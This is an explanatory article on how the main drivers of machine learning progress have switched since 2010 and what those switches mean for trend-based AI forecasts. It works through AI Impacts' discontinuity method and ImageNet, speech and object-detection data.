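# Past changes in what drove machine learning progress, and what they tell AI forecasters

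## What is a driver of machine learning progress, and why would past switches help a forecaster?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their abilities from data instead of from hand-written rules. A driver of progress is the method or input that accounts for most of a field's gains over a period, and a driver switch happens when a new main driver replaces the old one. Image recognition, translation, board games and language modelling have each gone through at least one switch since 2010. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) study these switches because many of their forecasts start from a trend, and the method behind the trend may stop producing gains. They then have to decide whether the trend will end too.

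In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of task that a leading model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, attribute this growth to two drivers. They argue that larger models and more data drove it at first, then levelled off because of the cost, and that training models to reason at length, which began with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, kept it going. If they are right, anyone who extends the trend for another five years is assuming that another driver will take over from reasoning training too.

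They also give the worry a mathematical form. A sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), grows almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point and levels off. Suppose that each technology follows a sigmoid, that k of them multiply together to give overall capability, and that their inflection points lie a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2.

Early on, every factor grows roughly in proportion to eˣ, so the product of k factors grows like eᵏˣ. Each factor stops contributing when it levels off. With three technologies, the growth goes from about e³ˣ to e²ˣ to eˣ, and it stops after the last inflection point. This result holds for a fixed list of technologies. The formula can't predict whether researchers will add another factor before the last one levels off, and past switches are the obvious place to look for evidence.

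Forecasts based on what current methods can do, rather than on a curve, run into the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes an earlier forecast that computers would compete well with human labour where people could specify the problem and measure success. Deep learning, the method behind most AI systems since the 2010s, overturned that forecast within about a decade.

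To use history, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases they treat as similar to the current one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. For example, if trends had survived six of eight past switches, the base rate of survival would be 75%. Past switches within machine learning are the most similar to the next one, but there are few of them. The wider history of technology offers many more cases, from ships to superconductors, but there is less reason to think they apply to machine learning.

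### Benchmarks, networks and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare systems from different teams and years. The aggregate trend is how the best result on a benchmark or index changes over time, whatever method produced it. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best scores are so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell systems apart. Its trend line then goes flat, even if the systems are still improving.

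A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value on to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. In supervised training, the network learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as photographs tagged with the object they show.

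*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations required to train a model. It is usually measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic. In 2024 the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a forecaster has to ask how much of a gain came from a new method and how much from more compute.

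### The main switches

Until 2012, the best image recognition systems relied on hand-engineered features, which are measurements of the picture that people designed and fed to a simpler learned classifier. That year AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, clearly outperformed those systems in the annual ImageNet contest, as *The AlexNet Moment* recounts. The field then switched to deep learning, which trains many-layered networks that learn their own features from data. Speech recognition made the same switch at about the same time.

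In Go and chess, programs that searched through possible moves with little or no learning gave way to programs that combine search with a neural network trained to judge positions. Machine translation moved from statistical tables of phrases to neural networks in the mid-2010s. From 2017, the transformer displaced the recurrent network in work on sequences such as text. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel and relates them through a mechanism called attention. Soon afterwards, language researchers took up self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns by predicting parts of unlabelled text and then adapts to a task. The most recent switch, in 2024, was to reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning (rewarding good outcomes) to teach language models to work through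 a problem at length before answering.

### What can happen to a trend at a switch

Five outcomes are possible, and the history of technology outside AI illustrates most of them. Many of the cases come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey that the research group AI Impacts began in order to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. The group last updated it substantially in 2020.

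1. The trend continues. The old line, extended, still predicts results after the switch within a stated margin, which is the meaning of "trend survival" here. Transatlantic cables went from copper to optical fibre around 1980, and total bandwidth across the ocean shows no jump of more than ten years anywhere between 1956 and 2018.
2. The trend jumps and then resumes its old slope. A series that gains two points a year, leaps ten points above its line and goes back to two a year will run five years ahead of its old schedule from then on.
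3. The slope steepens. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until a new class of ceramics appeared in the late 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.
4. The slope flattens. Airspeed records climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, because the will to develop a successor to the ramjet was lacking.
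5. Nobody can say, because the series is too short or the measure changed. The price of books in England fell sharply after the invention of printing, but the earlier price history is so ambiguous that AI Impacts could not tell whether the fall broke a trend.

Technologies that each improve steadily can still produce a jump or a bend in the overall trend, because the trend tracks only the best one. Grace (2020), one of the survey's main authors, gives the example of altitude records. If rockets climb a little higher every year, and improve faster than everything else that flies, the trend in the overall record bends when they take the lead. The trend can jump instead if a technology has to pass some threshold before it counts. Aeroplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when the first to do so averaged about four times the speed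 of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts that flight as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have flown that far, it would have beaten the ships' trend by about six years.

The next driver of machine learning progress may already exist and be improving steadily on some narrower measure, but a forecaster will not see it in a chart of record scores.

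### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived ahead of time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. The researchers decide whether the series so far looks linear or exponential and choose the stretch of it that represents the current trend. They take the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch, without fitting a line through all the points. They then work out how many years the new result would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed:

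years gained = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed.

In their example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention has now raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

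Subtracting the elapsed time is useful because a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up then doesn't count as a discontinuity. Dividing by the earlier rate is more awkward for machine learning. If the measure in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same jump to 800 would count as five years. A field that already moves quickly will therefore seldom show a large discontinuity, however impressive the new method. AI Impacts counts only discontinuities of at least ten years, which is a high bar for a benchmark with only a few years of history.

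The answer also depends on the scale. In an invented example, the best error rate on a benchmark is 40% in the first year, 30% in the second and 15% in the third, when a new method arrives.

| Scale | Earlier yearly rate | Progress in the third year, at that rate | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 10 percentage points | 1.5 years | 0.5 |
| Natural log of error | 0.29 | 2.4 years | 1.4 |
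| Inverse of error (1/error) | 0.83 | 4 years | 3 |

Every row uses the same data, but logs and inverses stretch the low end of the scale, where the new result lies, so the last step looks longer. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* favors them over raw error because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. For AlexNet, the three scales give 3, 4 and 6 years. The scale can also change which of the five outcomes a forecaster sees. If an error rate halves every year, the trend is a straight line on a log scale but appears to flatten on the raw scale, because the yearly gains shrink towards zero.

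The assumed shape of the curve can matter even more. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

### How common large jumps have been

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years' progress or more, and fifteen contained one of at least a hundred years. Many of these jumps occurred in noisy or sparse data, where the next point was hard to predict. AI Impacts therefore also judged, case by case, whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-formed trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a robust jump of more than a hundred years. Ten events produced all of these jumps,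 including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

The 32% is an upper bound on the base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts worked from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly, and picked measures partly because they looked likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts states that it was not trying to find the frequency of jumps in a well-specified reference class. Large robust jumps look much rarer when counted by time or by data point. They occurred about once per trend per thousand years and made up 1.4% of new data points, but they contributed about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

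Jumps were also more common in some kinds of measure than others. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, robust or not, for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. Measures closer to an activity's main purpose were smoother. A benchmark that researchers are working hard to beat seems closer to that smoother group, which would suggest a lower rate of jumps in machine learning, but the survey contains little direct evidence on this. It included two AI series, image recognition error and chess ratings, and neither had a jump of ten years.

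Fifteen of the survey's 38 trends changed their growth rate sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. That leaves six of the twenty trends with jumps in which no jump came with a sharp change of rate. The link between jumps and rate changes is the survey's most suggestive finding for driver switches. If it holds, a jump is a warning that the old growth rate may no longer apply. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, and it rests on the same hand-picked sample.

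Ge and colleagues propose that exponential progress in machine learning has lasted because breakthroughs kept arriving, and that it will end if they stop. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues from the same record that new methods have let progress continue whenever an old one stopped producing gains, so the next method will most likely start where the present one stops and continue at the same rate.

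## How many switches have there been, and when did each happen?

Writers who list the big changes in AI since 2010 name between two and four of them, and they often disagree about which ones.

Sources count the switches differently. Scott Alexander's May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms lists discoveries that led to today's large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before co-founding the automation company Mechanize, counts abilities instead, and described three "unlocks" in Patel's 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides AI's history into four paradigms, which are sets of theories and methods that researchers accept as a guide to their work. Pearce's *Machine Learning Eras and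 their Bottlenecks* has three eras, one per decade.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) sorts AI systems mainly by where their training data comes from. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, told Patel in November 2025 that the field had gone through an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and then an age of scaling, when they scaled up one recipe.

| List | What an entry is | Entries that begin in 2010 or later | Count |
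|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | A discovery on the way to LLMs | Modern deep learning (2010); transformer and LLM (2017); human feedback and chatbots (2022); reasoning before answering (2024) | 4 |
| Besiroglu, to Patel | An ability | Complex games (2015–2020); language; advanced reasoning, coding and perhaps mathematics | 3 |
| Sutskever, to Patel | A way of spending effort | Research (2012–2020); scaling (2020–2025); research again | 3 |
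| Dhar | A way of getting knowledge into a machine | Deep learning; general-purpose pretrained models (no start dates) | 2 |
| Pearce | A way of training | Supervised deep learning (2010s); self-supervised transformers (2020s) | 2 |
| Silver and Sutton | A source of data | Human data; experience (just beginning) | 2 |

The rise of large pretrained language models is the only change that appears in some form in all six lists, but its date varies by several years. Alexander puts it in 2017, with the transformer. Sutskever's age of scaling starts around 2020. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* likewise ties the start of Silver and Sutton's era of human data to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Dhar gives no start date, but writes that pretrained models caught the world's attention in 2023.

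The lists differ more on everything else. Games appear only in Besiroglu's list and in Silver and Sutton's earlier "era of simulation". Dhar deliberately leaves them out because he regards game-playing as search and optimisation on well-specified problems. His list also omits reasoning training, but his article came out in October 2024, a month after o1.

### Why the lists differ

Some of the disagreement is about whether a new architecture counts. An architecture is the layout of a network, while a training signal is the information used to correct the network's outputs during training. The transformer was a new architecture, but its inventors first trained it on human-translated sentences, which is ordinary supervised training. Self-supervised pretraining was a new signal, and researchers have also used it with recurrent networks. A list that separates architectures from signals will have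 two entries where Alexander ("Transformer, LLM") and Pearce ("Self-Supervised Transformers") each have one.

Dhar and Pearce name the same two switches since 2010, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both focus mainly on the work people must do for the machine. In Dhar's account, the expert systems of the mid-1960s to late 1980s needed specialists to state their knowledge as rules, which could take years or decades. Machine learning then let programs find the rules in data, but people still had to design the features. Deep learning removed most of that work, and pretrained models removed much of the need to prepare data for each task.

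Pearce identifies a bottleneck in each era. Hand-designed features limited the systems of the 2000s, and the amount of data people could label limited those of the 2010s. In the 2020s, the bottleneck is a mismatch between the pretraining objective and what users want from the model. Pearce argues that the field left each earlier era by avoiding its bottleneck while most researchers were still trying to ease it. For instance, many people worked on better features, but deep learning succeeded by making hand-designed features unnecessary. By this standard, the transformer is hard to count as a switch, because replacing a recurrent network with a transformer doesn't by itself reduce the labelling people have to do.

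In Silver and Sutton's account, reinforcement learning was important, then unimportant, then important again. In the era of simulation, programs learned by trial and error in games and other simulated tasks. Researchers then largely dropped this approach in favour of training on human text, which produced much more general systems. In the era of experience, Silver and Sutton expect AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. If they are right, a method that drove progress in the past can do so again, and a count of distinct methods would leave out that second switch to it.

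Besiroglu made his list for a different purpose, to work out how many more abilities, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, AI needs before it can do all remote work. He estimated that one ability had arrived about every three years, or with every thousandfold increase in training compute. The number of new abilities can differ from the number of switches, because an ability can improve without a change of method and a new method can improve an existing ability. His ten-year window also leaves out the arrival of deep learning in image recognition, which Alexander, Dhar and Pearce all treat as a major change.

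Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, the 2022 entry in Alexander's list, counts as a switch depends on the definition. This method trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and it turned language models into usable chatbots. Pearce treats it as a repair to the era of self-supervised transformers, and Silver and Sutton put it in the era of human data. Patel said in the Besiroglu interview that about 1% more compute was enough to turn a pretrained model into a competent chatbot. This suggests that pretraining supplied most of the ability, although a method that uses little compute can still produce large gains.

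The number of switches also depends on whether each field is counted separately. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), a review of language methods, dates the end of the mostly hand-crafted period in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language, to 2013. Word2vec, a neural method that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it, appeared that year. Image recognition had switched a year earlier, and translation switched a few years later. Alexander has one entry for all of this, while counting by field would give at least three. The larger count gives a forecaster more cases, but they aren't independent, since the same method spread from one field to the next.

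### Four ways to date a switch

A method can take decades to spread from its first publication to most papers in its field. A switch could be dated to the method's first publication, its first win on a major benchmark, the year most leading systems used it, or the year most papers did.

| Dating rule | Deep learning in vision | Transformer | Self-supervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | 1989 | 2017 | 2013 (word2vec) or 2018 (BERT) |
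| First major benchmark win | 2012 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Majority of leading systems | About 2013 | About 2018 | About 2019 |
| Majority of papers | Soon after 2012, as one researcher remembers it | 27% cited the original paper in 2021 | 46.7% cited BERT in 2021 |
| Lag from publication to majority of leading systems | About 24 years | About 1 year | About 1 or 6 years |

The date of first publication depends on which earlier network counts as the first version. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, 23 years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Alexander's list goes back to the multilayer perceptron of 1967, an early network with several layers, which would make the wait 45 years. There seems to have been no wait for the transformer, because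 the paper that introduced it in the summer of 2017 (Quanta Magazine, 2025) already reported a record score on a standard English–German translation test.

The lag therefore appears to shrink from decades to nothing, but this is partly because people define some methods more broadly than others. Deep learning is a large family of networks, while the transformer is a single design from one paper. The transformer's main ingredient, attention, is older. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) detected words whose meaning changed in language research and found that "attention" took on its technical sense around 2015, when researchers were adding the mechanism to recurrent networks.

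A benchmark win gives a switch a clear date, but the date depends on the benchmark. The 2018 date for pretraining comes from the language-test results of BERT, a transformer that Google pretrained to fill in missing words. Image benchmarks would give later dates for both the transformer and self-supervised pretraining.

The dates by which a majority of leading systems had switched are rougher estimates. They are based on entries to the ImageNet contest and the annual WMT translation contest, and on the top of the leaderboard for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Choosing different leading systems could shift each date by a year or so.

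The best evidence on papers comes from *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023). They interviewed 26 NLP researchers and counted citations in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP papers. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers cited BERT, the greatest concentration on one method the field had seen, and 27% cited the original transformer paper. The only other work to pass 20% in a single year was GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors, with 21% in 2019.

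No single paper reached a majority, but the methods may have. BERT is a transformer, so papers that cite either BERT or the original transformer paper are evidence of the transformer's spread. Their combined share in 2021 was between 46.7%, if every paper that cited the transformer paper also cited BERT, and 73.7%, if none cited both. However, Gururaja and colleagues point out that some papers cite BERT without using it. For vision, the only evidence is the impression of one interviewee who had worked in that field, who recalled that after AlexNet, every other paper seemed to take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on a new dataset.

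Dating a switch by when most papers use the new method may also put it too late. The interviewees described a cycle in which a key paper comes out, a wave of easy applications follows, and then large improvements on popular benchmarks become rarer. If that is typical, a method's share of papers could peak after its fastest gains are over.

Part of the lag is the time it takes to make a method work at scale. Alexander counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, and thinks most of that time went into scaling up. In the Sutskever interview, Patel said that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it as it proved effective with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, and added that the original experiments were small, with two graphics processors for AlexNet and no more than 64 for the transformer. In the 1990s, by contrast, researchers with good ideas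 could often run only demonstrations too small to convince anyone.

### Dates from the text of papers

Several groups have tried to track changes of method from what researchers write, mostly in NLP. *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles* (2020) identified the algorithms that papers mention and ranked them over time. Statistical machine learning entered the top ten in the late 1990s and became dominant after 2005, most of a decade later. The data stopped before 2016, too early to show how far deep learning would rise.

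*Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing* (2026) used a trained model to extract the methods, datasets, metrics and tools named in papers. It merged different names for the same thing, built a network for each year linking items that appeared together, and calculated each item's influence from that network. The number of items per paper has grown over time. When a typical paper combines more methods, it is harder to credit its results to any one of them, which is a problem for the idea of a single main driver.

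*Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines a paradigm as the general form that researchers give to a task, such as labelling each word or generating new text. It tracks the form used for each task from 2012 to 2021. Changes became more frequent, especially after pretrained language models appeared, because researchers recast their tasks into forms that suited those models. One switch in what drives progress can therefore produce many "paradigm shifts" in this sense, and a forecaster who counted each one as a switch would get far too many.

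Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, looked for the causes of such changes. They defined three variables that describe how a research topic evolves, and ran a causal discovery algorithm on the ACL Anthology. Such algorithms use statistical patterns in observational data to infer which variables influence which others. They then measured the strength of each influence and found that new tasks and methods did the most to change research topics, followed by datasets, while metrics had very little effect.

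This gives some support to counting switches by changes in methods. But causal discovery can give wrong results when something outside the data affects several variables, and cheaper computing could plausibly have changed both the methods and the tasks. The study also explains what researchers chose to work on, which may differ from what raised their scores.

### A working list

This list includes the eight switches that happened in 2010 or later and for which a benchmark or rating series has results from before and after. For measuring trends, the most useful date for a switch is the new method's first win on a major benchmark, because the method cannot affect the aggregate trend before then.

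| Switch | Date | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in image recognition | 2012 | Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 |
| Deep learning in speech recognition | About 2012 | May be the same switch as in images |
| Neural networks in translation | About 2015 | May be the same switch as in images |
| Search joined with learning in Go | 2016 | Dhar leaves out games |
| Search joined with learning in chess | 2017 | Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, adopted a neural network only in 2020 |
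| Transformer in place of recurrent networks | 2017 | Alexander and Pearce merge it with pretraining |
| Self-supervised pretraining in language | 2018 | Could start with word2vec in 2013 or GPT-3 in 2020 |
| Reasoning training in language models | 2024 | May be an addition to pretraining |

The date for Go is 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The date for chess is 2017, when AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero beat Stockfish.

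The list has eight switches if counted by field but five if counted by method, because deep learning accounts for three of the eight and the combination of search and learning for two. The count by method falls to four if AlphaGo is regarded as deep learning's arrival in games. Whether switches are counted by field or by method affects any base rate calculated from the list. If deep learning had left the trend intact in images, speech and translation, the trend would have survived three switches counted by field, but one counted by method.

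Reasoning training is the most disputed entry. In the Besiroglu interview, Patel argued that it had taken only a small fraction of total compute, so it looked like an easy addition to a pretrained model. Besiroglu replied that it looked easy only because of earlier work, and that building a reasoning model in 2015 would have seemed impossible. By November 2025, Sutskever was describing a move from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning. He cited claims on Twitter that companies now spent more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, which is weak evidence against Patel's view. Reasoning training can still count as a switch even though reasoning models begin with pretraining, because what matters is where the new gains come from. Pretrained models likewise kept the transformer.

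Sutskever's move to scaling in 2020 is not on the list, because larger training runs extended pretraining without replacing it. This is a judgment call, since a driver can be an input such as compute as well as a method. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about scaling. Some saw it as an obvious way to exploit a known method, while a minority thought it had given recent models surprising new abilities. They were also divided over prompting, which means getting a pretrained model to do a task by writing instructions for it. Several called it a paradigm shift, but most thought people were applying a method they already had, so it is not on the list either.

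Counting the "era of experience" as a separate switch would partly duplicate the entry for reasoning training, because Silver and Sutton cite the reinforcement learning behind a DeepSeek reasoning model as an early example of that era. Agents that learn continually from their own actions may deserve a separate entry if they begin to set records.

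## Did deep learning break the trends in image and speech recognition?

Researchers in image and speech recognition switched to deep learning at almost the same time, and both fields had already been using public tests for years. The switch affected the two trends differently. In image recognition, the record error rate dropped suddenly and then fell much faster than before. In speech recognition, deep learning ended a plateau of several years and brought the record back to roughly where an older trend would have put it.

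### What AlexNet replaced

A typical image classifier before 2012 worked in four steps.

1. It described small patches of the picture. The most common description, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), is a list of numbers that records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each part of a patch.
2. It compared each description with a codebook of typical patches and noted the closest match. Some later systems used Fisher vectors, which record how the patches differ from the typical ones.
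3. It pooled the results by counting how often each codebook entry appeared, both in the whole picture and in the cells of a grid laid over it. The grid preserved some information about where things were.
4. It passed the counts to a linear classifier, which multiplied each count by a learned weight and added up the results to get a score for each category.

People designed the first three steps, and only the last one learned from the labels. Researchers therefore tried to improve their systems by adding more kinds of description. The runner-up in the 2012 contest summed the scores of classifiers based on four kinds of description, according to the official results (ImageNet, 2012).

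AlexNet replaced the designed steps with layers of filters that it learned from the photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, the journal version of their 2012 paper) describes a network with five convolutional layers, three further layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. Training adjusted all the layers together, so a wrong final answer could change even the filters applied to small patches of a photograph.

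### AlexNet's jump

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Best top-5 error | Fall from the previous year | Winning method | Entries to the whole contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
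| 2010 | 28.2% | – | Hand-engineered features | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | Hand-engineered features | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | AlexNet | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | Convolutional network | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | GoogLeNet, a convolutional network | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% | ResNet, a convolutional network | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | Convolutional networks | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | SENet, a convolutional network | 115 |

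*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the error rates up to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu et al., 2017) gives the last two error rates and the number of entries.

AI Impacts treated the change from 2010 to 2011 as the earlier trend. The best error fell by 2.4 percentage points that year. AlexNet then cut it by 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead. The same steps on all three scales give these results:

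| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Earlier yearly gain | Gain in 2012 | Years of progress | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural log of error (%) | 3.34 | 3.25 | 2.80 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Inverse of error (1/fraction wrong) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Rounded, these are AI Impacts' figures of 3, 4 and 6 years, all below its ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

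This calculation is weak because the earlier trend consists of two points. AI Impacts says that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous". Two results also can't show how much progress varies from year to year, and a small change in either has a large effect on the estimate. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 24.8% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 1.5 years ahead on raw error and 3.2 years ahead on inverse error. If it had been 26.8%, the figures would have been 6.4 and 11.8 years, the latter large enough to count as a discontinuity. A difference of one point is quite possible, because the 2011 contest attracted only 15 entries, fewer than half as many as the year before.

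Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers also replaced some of the test's categories between 2010 and 2012, which could have made the pictures easier or harder to classify. But this can't explain AlexNet's lead. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that their design had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 data, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. In the 2012 contest, the runner-up had an error of 26.2% on the same pictures as AlexNet. Without AlexNet, the best result in 2012 would have been slightly worse than the best in 2011, so progress in hand-engineered systems may already have been slowing down.

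### The slope after 2012

AI Impacts measured only the jump in 2012. A forecaster can find out whether the rate of progress also changed by comparing the yearly gain before AlexNet with the average yearly gain after it.

| Scale | Yearly gain, 2010–2011 | Average yearly gain, 2012–2017 | Ratio | Years ahead of the old trend by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 2.8 points | 1.2 | 4 |
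| Natural log of error | 0.089 | 0.397 | 4.5 | 21 |
| Inverse of error | 0.33 | 7.7 | 23 | 117 |

The error fell by 9% in the year before AlexNet's win and by an average of 33% a year in the five years after it. On a log scale, the slope became more than four times as steep. By 2017 the record was about 21 years ahead of the old trend. About four of those years came from AlexNet's own jump, and most came from the faster progress that followed.

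The choice of scale matters even more for the slope than it did for the jump. A log scale avoids two problems with raw error. Error can't fall below zero, so a straight line on the raw scale was bound to fail eventually, and the 2010–2011 line reaches zero before 2022. Steady proportional gains also look like a slowdown on the raw scale. The slope of raw error hardly changed, so a forecaster using it could conclude that the field jumped ahead by three years and then went back to its old pace.

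The evidence is stronger for the change in slope than for the size of the jump. Even if the 2011 winner had scored 24.8%, the later average yearly gain on the log scale would still be about three times the earlier yearly gain. The later results are also easier to compare, because the ImageNet (2015) contest used the same classification data as in 2012.

The error fell by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, but the pace slowed to 21% a year from 2015 to 2017. By then there was little left to gain. *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts the error of a trained human at about 5%, which ResNet beat in 2015. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. Some of the remaining errors may have been mistakes or ambiguities in the labels, which better methods cannot remove.

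It is also hard to say how much of the faster pace came from the method itself. The number of entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016. Part of this rise came from new tasks, such as the object detection contest that began in 2013, but many more people were clearly working on these problems. Their extra effort would probably have sped up progress even with the old methods, and faster graphics processors may have helped too. But AlexNet's success was presumably one reason so many people joined. If so, the extra effort was an indirect effect of the switch, and forecasters estimating how such switches affect trends should include it.

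Large jumps can also happen long after a switch. The ImageNet contest had a localisation task, in which the program also had to draw a box around the object. The best error on this task fell by 21% in 2012, from 43% to 34%. It fell by 64% in 2015, from 25% to 9%, after convolutional networks had been winning the classification contest for three years. A forecaster who saw only the localisation scores would probably put the switch in the wrong year.

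### Object detection as a check

ImageNet has only a short history before 2012, so an older contest is useful for seeing the earlier trend. PASCAL VOC ran from 2005 to 2012, and one of its tasks was object detection, in which a program has to find every object from 20 categories and draw a box around each one. Programs are scored by mean average precision. Precision is the share of a program's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Average precision combines the two over the whole range of recall, and the final score is the mean of the average precisions for all the categories.

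Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe progress on object detection as slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains that came from combining several systems and making minor changes to methods that already worked. They were introducing a replacement for those methods, but they present this account as generally accepted, and the scores they list are consistent with it. On the 2010 test set, a popular hand-engineered system called the deformable part model scored 33.4%. The best system on the leaderboard when they published, which added information from a program that divides pictures into regions, scored 40.4%.

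In 2012 it was not obvious that AlexNet's success in image classification would carry over to object detection. Girshick and colleagues recall that researchers at that year's ImageNet workshop argued vigorously about what the result meant, mainly about how far it would apply to object detection on PASCAL VOC. Detection is harder to learn than classification because the program must also find the objects, and there were too few labelled examples to train a large network from scratch.

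Their system, R-CNN, solved both problems. It used an existing method to pick out about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object. It stretched or squeezed each region to a fixed size, ran it through a network like AlexNet to get a list of 4,096 numbers, and passed the list to a linear classifier for each category. To make up for the lack of examples, the researchers trained the network first on the ImageNet classification data and then on PASCAL VOC. R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 test set, 13.3 points above the previous best.

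A comparison in the R-CNN paper shows how much of this gain came from the learned features. An earlier system picked out regions by the same method but described them with hand-engineered features, and it scored 35.1%. It needed about 360,000 numbers for each region, nearly ninety times as many as R-CNN. R-CNN scored 50.2% without its final step, which corrected the position of the boxes, so most of the difference between the two systems came from replacing the features. But the learned features had been trained on over a million labelled ImageNet photographs, so the gain was partly due to more data.

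The size of the jump in years is only a rough estimate, because Girshick and colleagues list the scores of individual systems rather than the record for each year. If the seven-point gain from the deformable part model to the best system before R-CNN took three years, the earlier rate was 2.3 points a year. At that rate, R-CNN's gain would have taken 5.7 years. It took about one, so R-CNN was about five years ahead of the trend. If the earlier gains were slower, the jump was larger.

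The R-CNN result supports the ImageNet result because the jump was similar in size and came after several years of slow improvement in hand-engineered methods. That slow improvement makes it less likely that ImageNet's small gain in 2011 was just a bad year. The two results aren't independent, though, since R-CNN was built from a network trained on ImageNet.

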